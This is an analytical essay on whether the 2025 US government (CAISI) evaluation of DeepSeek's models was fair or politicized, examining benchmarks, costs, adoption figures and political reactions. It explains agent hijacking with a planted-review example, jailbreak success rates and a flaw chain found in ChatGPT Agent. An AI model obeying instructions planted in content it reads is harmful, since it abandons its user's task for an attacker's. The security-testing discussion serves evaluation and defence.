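# Was the 2025 US government evaluation of DeepSeek's AI models objective or politicized?

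## What CAISI was told to do and what it reported

On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an AI testing unit of the US Department of Commerce, published an evaluation of three AI models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI compared them with four American models and reported that the DeepSeek models performed worse, cost more to use, were easier for attackers to manipulate and more often repeated claims of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), no government agency had previously issued a comprehensive assessment of DeepSeek against leading American models.

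CAISI, a government body, was ranking US models against DeepSeek's on the instructions of an administration that openly wanted the US to win. The ranking also had practical uses, since companies were choosing between these models and some members of Congress were trying to ban DeepSeek from government devices. So it matters whether a tester with no stake in the outcome would have got the same numbers. A political order does not by itself make a measurement inaccurate, so the order, the tests and the wording of the results need separate checks.

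### DeepSeek and open-weight models

DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025, when it released R1. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, credited the model with high performance at a low training cost. R1 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights (the numbers that determine how it answers) and run it on their own machines. Customers of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, must send each request to computers that the developer controls.

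Open weights suit startups that want to adapt a model, researchers who need to look inside one, and firms with data too sensitive to send to an outside company. Researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) argue that users adopted DeepSeek's models because they were free, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many jobs, not because they were the best at everything. A higher score for the best American model matters little to those users, but a finding about cost or security could matter much more.

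### CAISI and its ties to American developers

CAISI sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops standards for American industry. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and had no direct power to regulate, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial wiki page. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June 2025. Carvao (2025), writing the next day, saw the emphasis move from safety to "secure innovation" and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory. A statement quoted by MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, treated the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under another name. (The unit has since changed its name again, to CAISSI. The added "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that President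 Trump ordered the government to use for AI, as reported by Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*.)

Measurement is only part of the unit's job. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now lists duties that include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to secure American dominance of international standards. The same staff are supposed to be the industry's main contact in the government and to evaluate foreign adversaries' models.

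CAISI also had a working relationship with the makers of all four American models in the comparison. It signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project page. The agreements are voluntary and involve real testing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published eighteen days before the DeepSeek evaluation, describes how CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI found two security flaws and combined them with an attack on the AI itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using. CAISI told OpenAI, which fixed the flaws within one business day.

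That episode can support either side of the argument. It is evidence that CAISI's staff can and will break an American product, but also that an American developer on good terms with CAISI can fix a weakness before the public hears of it, which helps the developer in any later security comparison. The flaws were in one product, though, and nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that CAISI went easy on the company's models when it tested them against DeepSeek's.

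### The order in the AI Action Plan

The instruction to test Chinese models came from the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy of 23 July 2025. The online policy archive AGORA keeps a copy as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan contains two relevant orders, in different places and with different purposes.

Under the heading "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values", the administration directs CAISI to research and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of leading Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". In the same short list, it instructs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks. The list has no matching test for American models. Instead, the administration says federal agencies should buy only from developers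 whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

The other order, in a passage on national security, directs CAISI to work with national security agencies to assess security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" that could come from using adversaries' AI. These risks include backdoors, hidden functions that someone could trigger later. CAISI must also assess what American and adversary systems can do, how widely people are adopting foreign ones, and the state of international competition. Most of the 2025 evaluation follows this list fairly closely, although NIST announced no finding about backdoors.

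The assignment's political content is explicit. The administration chose the country and, in the first order, the kind of bias to look for. In the same document, it also gave the Commerce Department the job of promoting American technology, by assembling packages of chips, models and software for export to allies. But the plan contains no instruction about the result. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves CAISI free to withhold results, and outsiders could not easily tell if it withheld one that embarrassed American firms. CAISI has continued to publish, however, and NIST's list of its work includes evaluations of DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, later that year.

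### How CAISI ran the tests

CAISI delivered its report about ten weeks after the plan came out. The report runs to 69 pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025). It compared three DeepSeek models with four US reference models. The DeepSeek models were R1, a later revision called R1-0528, and V3.1, which performed best of the three. The US models were OpenAI's GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5-mini, the open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. DeepSeek released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, in the same week as the report, and Tom's Hardware suggested that this might make some of the results moot. The release does date the results, but CAISI could hardly have included a model that came out within days of publication.

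The comparison used 19 benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models, and 13 of them measured performance. Some were public, including well-known tests of software engineering, general knowledge and contest mathematics. CAISI built others privately with universities and other federal agencies. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark, but a developer may have trained its model on the questions, deliberately or not. A private benchmark avoids that problem, but outsiders have to trust the people who wrote it. CAISI wrote its own test for party narratives because, as Tom's Hardware noted, no standard one existed.

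Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself rather than using DeepSeek's online service. The results therefore describe the downloadable models and do not cover any extra filters in DeepSeek's own app or what the company does with its users' data. Ticong also inferred that any censorship that appears when an American tester runs the model on American machines must be in the weights, so a company that downloads the model gets it too.

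One of CAISI's security tests measured agent hijacking. An AI agent is a model that can act, for instance by reading email, searching websites or filling in a calendar. An attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions in material it reads, so that it abandons the user's task for the attacker's. Suppose someone asks an agent to pick a hotel, and one of the hotel reviews contains a line telling any AI that reads it to put "buy balloons" in the user's calendar. An agent that adds the entry has been hijacked, because it should have treated the line as part of the review and kept comparing hotels. CAISI ran tests of this sort with AgentDojo, a public framework from researchers at ETH Zurich, which NIST describes as a set of simulated office, travel, Slack and banking settings. CAISI had already tried AgentDojo on an American model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it did not build this test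 with DeepSeek in mind.

In jailbreaking, the attacker is the user, who words a request so that a model answers what it would normally refuse. For example, if a school's homework helper is set up to refuse to give answers, a pupil can jailbreak it by rewording a question until it gives the answer. The difference matters to anyone deploying a model because hijacking mostly endangers the user, while jailbreaking mostly endangers whoever the user might want to harm.

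### The six headline findings

NIST announced the results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, under six headings:

- On capability, the best US model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks.
- On cost, one US reference model was 35% cheaper on average than V3.1 at a similar level of performance.
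- In the hijacking tests, agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow the planted instructions.
- Under a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the US reference models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many CCP narratives, meaning party claims that CAISI classed as inaccurate or misleading, as the US models did.
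- Downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

The findings compare DeepSeek with different US models: whichever did best for capability, a single model for cost (GPT-5-mini, according to Axios), and the reference models as a group for jailbreaking. No single US model beats DeepSeek on every count in this list, though a reader could easily think that one does. The jailbreaking result gives two rates, which show how large the problem is, whereas "12 times" and "four times" are ratios that could describe either common or rare behaviour.

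Some press reports misstated the results. Tom's Hardware wrote that the American models won all the tests, but NIST had written "almost every". MeriTalk made an arithmetic error when it reported that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more than a comparable American one. If GPT-5-mini costs 35% less than V3.1, then V3.1 costs about 54% more than GPT-5-mini.

### How far DeepSeek had spread

A rise of nearly 1,000% means downloads grew almost elevenfold. The count starts in the month DeepSeek released R1, before most people had heard of the company, so a large percentage increase was likely. Ticong reported a figure that is easier to interpret. V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model in the comparison received in its first month.

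That fits poorly with NIST's summary, in which DeepSeek lags behind US models in "performance, cost, security and adoption". DeepSeek may well lag in adoption if one counts the users of closed products such as ChatGPT. But the only adoption figure in the announcement is the growth in DeepSeek's downloads, which does not support the claim. Among open-weight models the evidence suggests the opposite, and the Stanford HAI researchers judged that Chinese models appeared to be pulling ahead of American ones in reach.

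They also warned that nobody can fully measure how much the models are used, because people can run an open model anywhere without telling anyone. One download may serve a hobbyist or a company with a million customers. Still, later evidence supports CAISI's finding that adoption was growing. *Two Loops*, a paper by Luong (2026) for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, counted more than 100,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face that were derived from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. In November 2026, a report from Republican committee chairs, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. Of the six findings, the growth in adoption is probably the least disputed.

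### The report's own caveats

CAISI described its results as preliminary. In passages that MeriTalk quoted, it wrote that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and that including models in the report did not imply endorsement or "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". Such disclaimers are normal for a standards agency, but they are hard to reconcile with the announcement, which opens with the claim that DeepSeek's models lag behind American ones and includes Lutnick's comment that "American AI dominates".

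Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, a weaker source because it is unsigned, lists more specific limits. According to the article, CAISI acknowledged that pairing V3.1 with a smaller American model was an imperfect way to compare costs, and that the findings held only for the configurations and subject areas it had tested. CAISI also warned that scores on the same benchmark can vary with the tools an agent has, the amount of text it may generate and chance. NIST left all these caveats out of its announcement.

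## Who welcomed the report, who rejected it, and why

China hawks, the politicians and analysts who favour tighter restrictions on Chinese technology, treated CAISI's results as confirmation of a danger they had described for months. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, called the report a political attack. The two sides still agree on some of the numbers. Hartford accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than American ones, and at least one hawk thought the scores showed how fast DeepSeek was catching up.

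### The members of Congress who asked for the tests

Some of the hawks had requested an evaluation before the AI Action Plan existed. In May 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then its senior Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute's Role* (2025), they wanted the institute that became CAISI to look for weaknesses in the most advanced Chinese models and benchmark them against American ones. Their committee had already investigated DeepSeek and concluded that the company sent Americans' data to China, manipulated its model's answers as Chinese law requires, and might have taken American technology through distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

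Seven Republican senators sent Lutnick a different list of requests in a letter on 1 August (Office of Senator Young, 2025). They asked the department to look for backdoors in Chinese open models, trace any American data that reached the Chinese military, and report whether Chinese developers had obtained chips banned under US export controls. They also asked how Lutnick planned to use CAISI.

A Democrat co-signed the House letter, which requested much the same comparison two months before the plan came out. That weakens the charge that the Trump administration invented the evaluation for its own ends. But both letters also show that the report's most eager readers had made up their minds about DeepSeek before CAISI tested anything. CAISI gave the House members roughly what they wanted. The senators got less, because NIST's announcement contains nothing about backdoors, the Chinese military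 or smuggled chips.

### A device ban and the Huawei comparison

Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, said in a statement to Axios that he hoped the findings would win "more bipartisan support" for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, and for later laws against AI programs that foreign adversaries could use for "malign purposes". The hijacking result supports the case for the Act, because an agent that obeys planted instructions is a poor choice for a machine with official email on it. CAISI did not test DeepSeek's own service, so its results don't show where the app sends what an official types, which is another obvious worry about having it on a government phone.

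Divyansh Kaushik of Beacon Global Strategies, a Washington consultancy, told Axios that Chinese models were easy to subvert, prone to Communist Party narratives and spreading fast, "like Huawei on steroids". Hawks often compare the models to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. The seven senators had also made the comparison, and Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, made it most fully in their joint report of 20 November 2026.

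The chairmen wrote in the report on the House Homeland Security Committee website that a House committee had warned in 2012 that equipment from two Chinese firms, Huawei and ZTE, threatened American networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think a model would be harder to remove than a radio on a cell tower, since anyone can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. On this view, a government that waits for proof of harm has waited too long. The argument therefore requires only some evidence of risk and fast adoption, both of which CAISI had reported, rather than a finding as dramatic as a backdoor.

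The chairmen have used federal test results at least twice, though the 2025 evaluation is not clearly the source either time. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) quotes their letter to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In the letter, they wrote that "federal testing" had found party-approved narratives in leading Chinese models at rates "far exceeding" those of American ones. They did not name CAISI, but the claim closely resembles CAISI's finding about DeepSeek. In the foreword to the November report, they cited NIST as the source for calling a newer system from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks.

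By then the hawks' emphasis had changed. In 2025 Lutnick said DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". Fourteen months later the chairmen wrote that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The two statements are compatible, since they concern different models and a model can be both capable and easy to subvert. But the hawks wanted restrictions whether Chinese models scored badly or well, so a sceptic could reasonably conclude that the capability scores were never their main reason.

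### Hawks who drew other lessons

Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, took CAISI's scores as a warning about American policy. In FDD's *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), published a week after the evaluation, Burnham agreed that the US was ahead "for now" and that DeepSeek had serious security flaws, but noted that DeepSeek came close to parity in science and mathematics and that its newer models did far better than its older ones. DeepSeek had made this progress while US export controls were supposed to be limiting its access to advanced chips, so Burnham concluded that the controls were too weak. Burnham proposed widening them, including to chip-design software, and ending the hiring freeze that left the Commerce Department short of people to enforce the controls.

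The same progress can support the opposite conclusion. CGTN's *Innovation or 'theft'?*, a commentary from China's state broadcaster, cites two Georgetown University analysts, John Bansemer and Kyle Miller, for the view that the controls sped up Chinese researchers' work by pushing them to find ways around their hardware limits. Burnham's best reply is that DeepSeek still depends on American chips and may have got some through shell companies in Southeast Asia, though Burnham calls this allegation unproven. CAISI's scores measure how good DeepSeek's models were, so they can't settle a dispute about how good the models would have been with no controls, or with stricter ones.

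Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, wanted much more testing. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) repeated CAISI's hijacking figure, writing that agents built on DeepSeek are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than "their U.S. counterparts". That wording is looser than NIST's, which compared one DeepSeek model with US frontier models on average. Remler also used the present tense, though the model was about a year old. He used the old figure partly because there was little else to cite. He complained that by June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all of them weeks or months late.

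Remler therefore recommended, first, that Commerce publish a national security risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese model's release. The case for speed is that open weights spread at once and nobody can recall them. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and CAISI reported on it in September, by which time many companies had already chosen their models. Three days would probably be enough to run a fixed set of automated tests, but not to write new ones or look closely at odd results, so the faster assessments would be somewhat less reliable.

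Remler also objected to the kind of ranking that led NIST's announcement. Remler wrote that policy based on who is ahead "breeds complacency when the U.S. lead grows and defeatism when the gap narrows". A Chinese model that can run a cyberattack by itself is a threat whether or not an American model can run a better one. Remler wanted the government to test what Chinese systems can do in absolute terms, which would make "American AI dominates" close to irrelevant as a security finding. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler (2026) argued that neither a general ban on advanced Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests.

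Even the House chairmen accept that companies have sensible reasons to choose Chinese models. Their letter to the delivery company DoorDash, quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), lists competitive performance, lower cost, easier customization and less dependence on a few closed providers. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says the chairmen's November report makes 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, having the government evaluate such models systematically, and building an American open-weight alternative. Many open-source developers could support building that alternative. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at FDD, told Smalley that the report mattered because it explained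 the risk of America not competing seriously in cheap open models.

### The argument over whether CAISI should keep publishing

In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Senator Ted Budd, one of the seven who had written to Lutnick the year before, wrote a letter protesting the reported order that CAISI stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He cited the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation as an example of why the work should stay public, saying it helped researchers and businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". In August Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, also complained to the Commerce Department. He wanted CAISI to keep studying manipulation in Chinese models' answers and objected that the results were no longer being published (Khanna, 2026). NIST's list of CAISI's work includes an evaluation of a Zhipu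 model from later in 2026, so the halt was either partial or temporary.

This episode counts against the simplest version of the propaganda theory. An administration that valued CAISI only as a source of bad news about China would have had little reason to quiet it, and members of both parties evidently thought its findings worth having. But the episode also raises doubts about CAISI's independence. If the White House can decide when CAISI publishes, readers can't assume that the evaluations they see are a fair sample of all those it carried out.

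### Hartford's case against the report

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford makes the open-source case at length and calls the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford labels the conclusions about motive as personal opinion. One developer's essay isn't evidence of what open-source developers in general thought, but readers can check its argument step by step.

Hartford starts by saying that CAISI's report contains no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data, although people online had reacted as if it did. Readers can test part of this by downloading the weights, running the model and watching their network traffic. Hartford says they will see the model send nothing.

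Hartford then separates three ways of using DeepSeek. The company's own app and online service send prompts to servers in China, which Hartford accepts is a real problem. Running the weights on a private machine sends no data to anyone. When another company hosts the model, privacy depends on that company. Hartford accuses NIST of deliberately conflating these cases by counting downloads as a sign of spreading danger, even though a downloaded model can't send data to Beijing.

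Hartford objects that CAISI left out other open models, older American models and any test for American bias, and gave no method for its cost figures. Hartford considers its private benchmarks advocacy because outsiders can't reproduce them. As evidence of motive, Hartford cites the order in the AI Action Plan and Lutnick's statement, and argues that DeepSeek's real offence was to give away something that American companies sell. If the Chinese government issued a similar report on Llama, the open-weight models from the American company Meta, Hartford expects that Americans would call it protectionism. Hartford doesn't object to a government promoting its own industry, as long as it admits to doing so.

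The distinction between the weights and the service is correct, and useful to anyone choosing a model. The seven senators conflated the two by asking in a single letter about open models and about data flowing back to Chinese servers. CAISI did this less, because it tested the weights themselves, and its main security findings don't depend on data going to China. A DeepSeek agent running on a private machine in the US, with access to its owner's email, could still obey a malicious message and send a password to a criminal. Hartford's network test shows only that the weights don't transmit anything by themselves. It would not reveal the agent's weakness in advance, or a backdoor that changes the model's answers when a certain phrase appears.

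The argument about motive has better support than the claim of fabrication. The administration did order the evaluation as part of a plan to win a commercial and strategic race. Congress has since openly linked promoting American open models with publicising the risks of Chinese ones, in legislation described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The claim of fabrication is weaker because Hartford concedes much of what CAISI found, including the presence of Chinese government views and the jailbreaking result, which Hartford attributes to a smaller budget for safety training.

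Hartford openly acknowledges a stake in the matter. Hartford makes "uncensored" models such as Dolphin, which are meant to answer requests that most commercial models refuse. These models would do badly on a jailbreaking test, which gives better scores to models that keep refusing. The underlying disagreement is about who should prevent misuse. Hartford wants developers to put separate filters around a model and let the model itself do what its user asks. This can work well for a company with customers to protect, but it doesn't stop someone who downloads the weights to do harm, because that person will leave out the filter.

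Hartford and Remler both trace the party narratives to Chinese law, which according to Remler requires AI systems to "reflect socialist core values". Remler treats these narratives as a security threat because the model brings the party's views into other countries' software. Hartford considers them an unsurprising bias that users should know about, as with any model.

### Responses from China

DeepSeek, the Chinese foreign ministry and the Chinese embassy in Washington do not appear to have replied publicly to the evaluation. A short answer at a press briefing may have gone unnoticed, and silence from DeepSeek would not mean that it accepted the findings. The Chinese criticism that exists is about how the United States treats Chinese AI more generally.

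In its commentary, which does not mention CAISI, CGTN complains that Americans judge Chinese AI by where its developers come from instead of by "performance benchmarks or technical merit". It says American politicians present routine techniques such as distillation, which Google, Microsoft and Meta also use, as theft when a Chinese company is involved. CGTN calls for objective experiments and verifiable data. CAISI's public benchmarks partly meet that demand, but Lutnick's phrase "American vs. adversary AI", in the NIST announcement, is a good example of the labelling that CGTN describes.

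China's commerce ministry made a similar complaint in 2026, after a White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot of secretly copying one of Anthropic's models. The ministry said the American charges had no factual basis and amounted to double standards and "AI hegemonism", according to *美国警告制裁中国AI公司 北京反控美企蒸馏模型并威胁反制*, a Chinese-language report by the German broadcaster DW. It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry was responding to the intellectual property dispute and the threat of sanctions, not to the DeepSeek tests.

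The nearest thing to a direct answer is a response to Remler's *Red Lines*, which repeats CAISI's hijacking figure. In September 2026 the Chinese business site Huxiu carried a translation of *Red Lines* by the journal *Wenhua Zongheng*, titled *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a headline about American hawks admitting defeat on two fronts. In the introduction, the journal's editors called the report a product of "confrontational" thinking and said that the security threats it describes ultimately served to lobby the American state to suppress China. They argued that hawks call cheap Chinese AI dangerous because it threatens US control over much of the world's software, payment systems and satellite positioning. The US can use that control as a weapon, they said, as it did when it restricted Russia's access to some American software after the invasion of Ukraine.

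Remler makes almost the same argument with the countries reversed, saying that widespread use of Chinese AI creates dependencies that give the party leverage. Both sides assume that a technology's supplier can later withhold it or raise its price. That assumption is weak for open weights, because a company that has already downloaded DeepSeek's V3.1 can keep running it whatever Beijing decides. It is more plausible for future versions. The House chairmen say that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

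## Were the capability, cost and security comparisons fair?

Eric Hartford, the developer who called the evaluation a political attack, complained that CAISI left out the comparisons that would have been more favorable to DeepSeek. CAISI has published capability scores for each model, so readers can check how much the choice of comparison models matters.

### V3.1 against each American model

In December 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reprinted some of its earlier scores for comparison. The reprinted scores cover eight benchmarks, and each is the percentage of tasks a model solved.

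| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Hacking | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge, many languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
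| SMT 2025 | Contest maths | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Contest maths | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

NIST's headline comparison set V3.1 against the best American score on each of eight benchmarks. GPT-5 had the best score on five and Opus 4 on three, so V3.1 was being compared with two models, but GPT-5 alone would have beaten it on all eight. The lead varied widely. It was 33.5 points on Cybench, which tests hacking, 11.9 on SWE-bench Verified, and 1.2 on MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge. Lutnick's "trailing far behind" describes the hacking gap fairly but overstates the gap in general knowledge.

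V3.1 beats Opus 4 on three of the eight tests (both maths contests and, by half a point, GPQA). It beats gpt-oss on six and loses only on the two hacking tests. The comparison with gpt-oss matters most to a company that has to run a model on its own machines, because it can't download GPT-5 or Opus 4. Such a company would have done better with V3.1 for fixing software or doing maths. NIST could have announced, just as accurately, that DeepSeek's best model beat the American open-weight model on most of these tests.

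Some of the gaps are also less reliable than they look. OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so V3.1's 14.3-point deficit there is a difference of about four problems. But the gap on Cybench is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

### Did CAISI's setup hold DeepSeek back?

A model's score on SWE-bench depends partly on the software that lets it open files, run code and try again. CAISI's score for DeepSeek's older R1 was 25.4%, while DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives 49.2%.

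Two other comparisons with the same paper look better for CAISI. It scored R1 at 87.5% on MMLU-Pro, where DeepSeek reported 84.0%, and at 72.6% on GPQA, where DeepSeek reported 71.5%. CAISI was evidently running the model properly when it only had to answer questions. R1 fell short of DeepSeek's reported score when it had to work as an agent. In a later evaluation, CAISI acknowledged that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its instructions to the model, its agent software and its limits on how much text a model may use.

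Results from one old model can't show whether the American models lost as many points. To reverse the headline result, CAISI's setup would have had to lower V3.1's score by about 12 points more than Opus 4's on SWE-bench, and by 33 points more than GPT-5's on Cybench. A 12-point difference is possible, but a claim of a 33-point difference would need some evidence.

CAISI used more safeguards against this problem in its later work. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI reproduced two of the developer's scores to rule out configuration errors. It also used the developer's recommended maths prompt, without which the model scored 5–10% lower.

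### Price per token and cost per task

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. A model with a lower price per token can still cost more to use if it takes more tokens to finish a job. For example, a job that takes three million tokens at $1 per million costs $3, while the same job done in one million tokens at $2 per million costs $2.

CAISI compared the cost of completing tasks. According to Ticong, DeepSeek had the lower list price, but once CAISI counted retries and tool use, GPT-5-mini matched or beat V3.1 for about 35% less. That figure is an average over 13 benchmarks. Hartford wrote that DeepSeek's models "allegedly cost more per token", which misstates CAISI's finding that they cost less per token but more per task.

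The heading in NIST's announcement, "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", is too broad, because the sentence below it compares only one DeepSeek model with one American model.

Another objection is that CAISI ignored people who run DeepSeek on their own machines and pay for hardware and electricity instead of tokens. A company that keeps its machines busy all day might pay less than any list price, while one whose machines sit idle would probably pay more. Neither could estimate its spending from CAISI's figure. The figure is useful to the many customers who buy by the token, but this is a good objection to the general claim that DeepSeek costs more.

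The release of V3.2-Exp in the same week, at lower prices, is a more serious problem for the cost finding than for the capability scores, because a price cut changes the cost comparison immediately, while a new model's capabilities aren't known until it is tested. If V3.2-Exp needed as many tokens per task as V3.1, any price cut of more than 35% would have eliminated GPT-5-mini's average cost advantage. NIST could at least have added a note about the new prices, but its announcement, last updated in November 2025, still covers only the three older models.

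### The 2026 evaluation, where DeepSeek was cheaper

On 1 May 2026 CAISI published its evaluation of a much stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. This time the DeepSeek model was cheaper than its US comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. A single average can hide how much the results varied, from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

CAISI explained that it chose the American model by removing those that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This filter is flawed because a model with a high price per token can still be cheap per task if it uses few tokens, which was the point of the 2025 comparison. But the filter also matched DeepSeek against a low-priced American rival, so it is hard to see as a trick to make DeepSeek look cheap or expensive. CAISI then counted costs only on tasks that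 both models solved, which leaves out money spent on failures.

The listed prices help to explain why the results varied so much:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input (text the model has already processed) | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Even if both models use the same number of tokens, which one is cheaper depends on the job. Reading a million tokens of new documents and writing 50,000 tokens about them costs $1.91 with V4 Pro and $0.98 with GPT-5.4 mini. An agent that reads 100,000 new tokens, rereads 900,000 cached ones and writes 100,000 costs $0.54 with V4 Pro and $0.59 with GPT-5.4 mini.

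CAISI published a similar cost comparison that favored DeepSeek, and gave that result its own heading. This is evidence against the idea that CAISI designed its cost method to make DeepSeek look bad, though it doesn't prove that the 2025 figure was right.

### How CAISI measured an eight-month lag

CAISI estimated that V4 Pro's capabilities were about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures were more favorable, putting the model close to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

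CAISI combined many benchmarks into one scale using item response theory, a method from school examinations. The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, choosing the values that best fit all the results. A model's chance of solving a task depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty. On the published scale, every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks at a difficulty where V4 Pro solves half. GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, which is too close to V4 Pro's score to tell which model is more capable, given the margins of error.

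The disagreement with DeepSeek comes mostly from the choice of tests. V4 Pro was within three points of GPT-5.5 on three maths contests. It was 33 points behind on ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning), 34 behind on PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) and 39 behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges). CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test among the nine benchmarks in the results table. An evaluation weighted mainly toward maths and science would show a much shorter lag.

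CAISI wrote that it had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. It could still have favored American models by committing to the kinds of tests on which they usually do well.

### The objection to private benchmarks

Sceptics noticed that CAISI itself had built two of the three tests with the widest gaps. Hartford had already complained in 2025 that outsiders couldn't reproduce CAISI's private benchmarks.

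The objection is weak against the 2025 capability ranking, because the benchmarks in the first table above are enough to show GPT-5 ahead, and they are public, so a critic can rerun them. It is stronger against the eight-month figure, but less so than it first seems. CAISI later described the hacking challenges as public, and the ARC-AGI-2 questions belong to a separate organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation. PortBench is the only one of the three for which readers must rely entirely on CAISI's word.

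Secret questions also guard against high scores that come from training on the test. V4 Pro did well on many public tests and badly on ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, whose questions were not public. Such training could explain the gap, but so could those two tests measuring things that DeepSeek's models do badly. An outside group with access to PortBench could help decide between these explanations, but CAISI says only that it plans to publish a fuller description.

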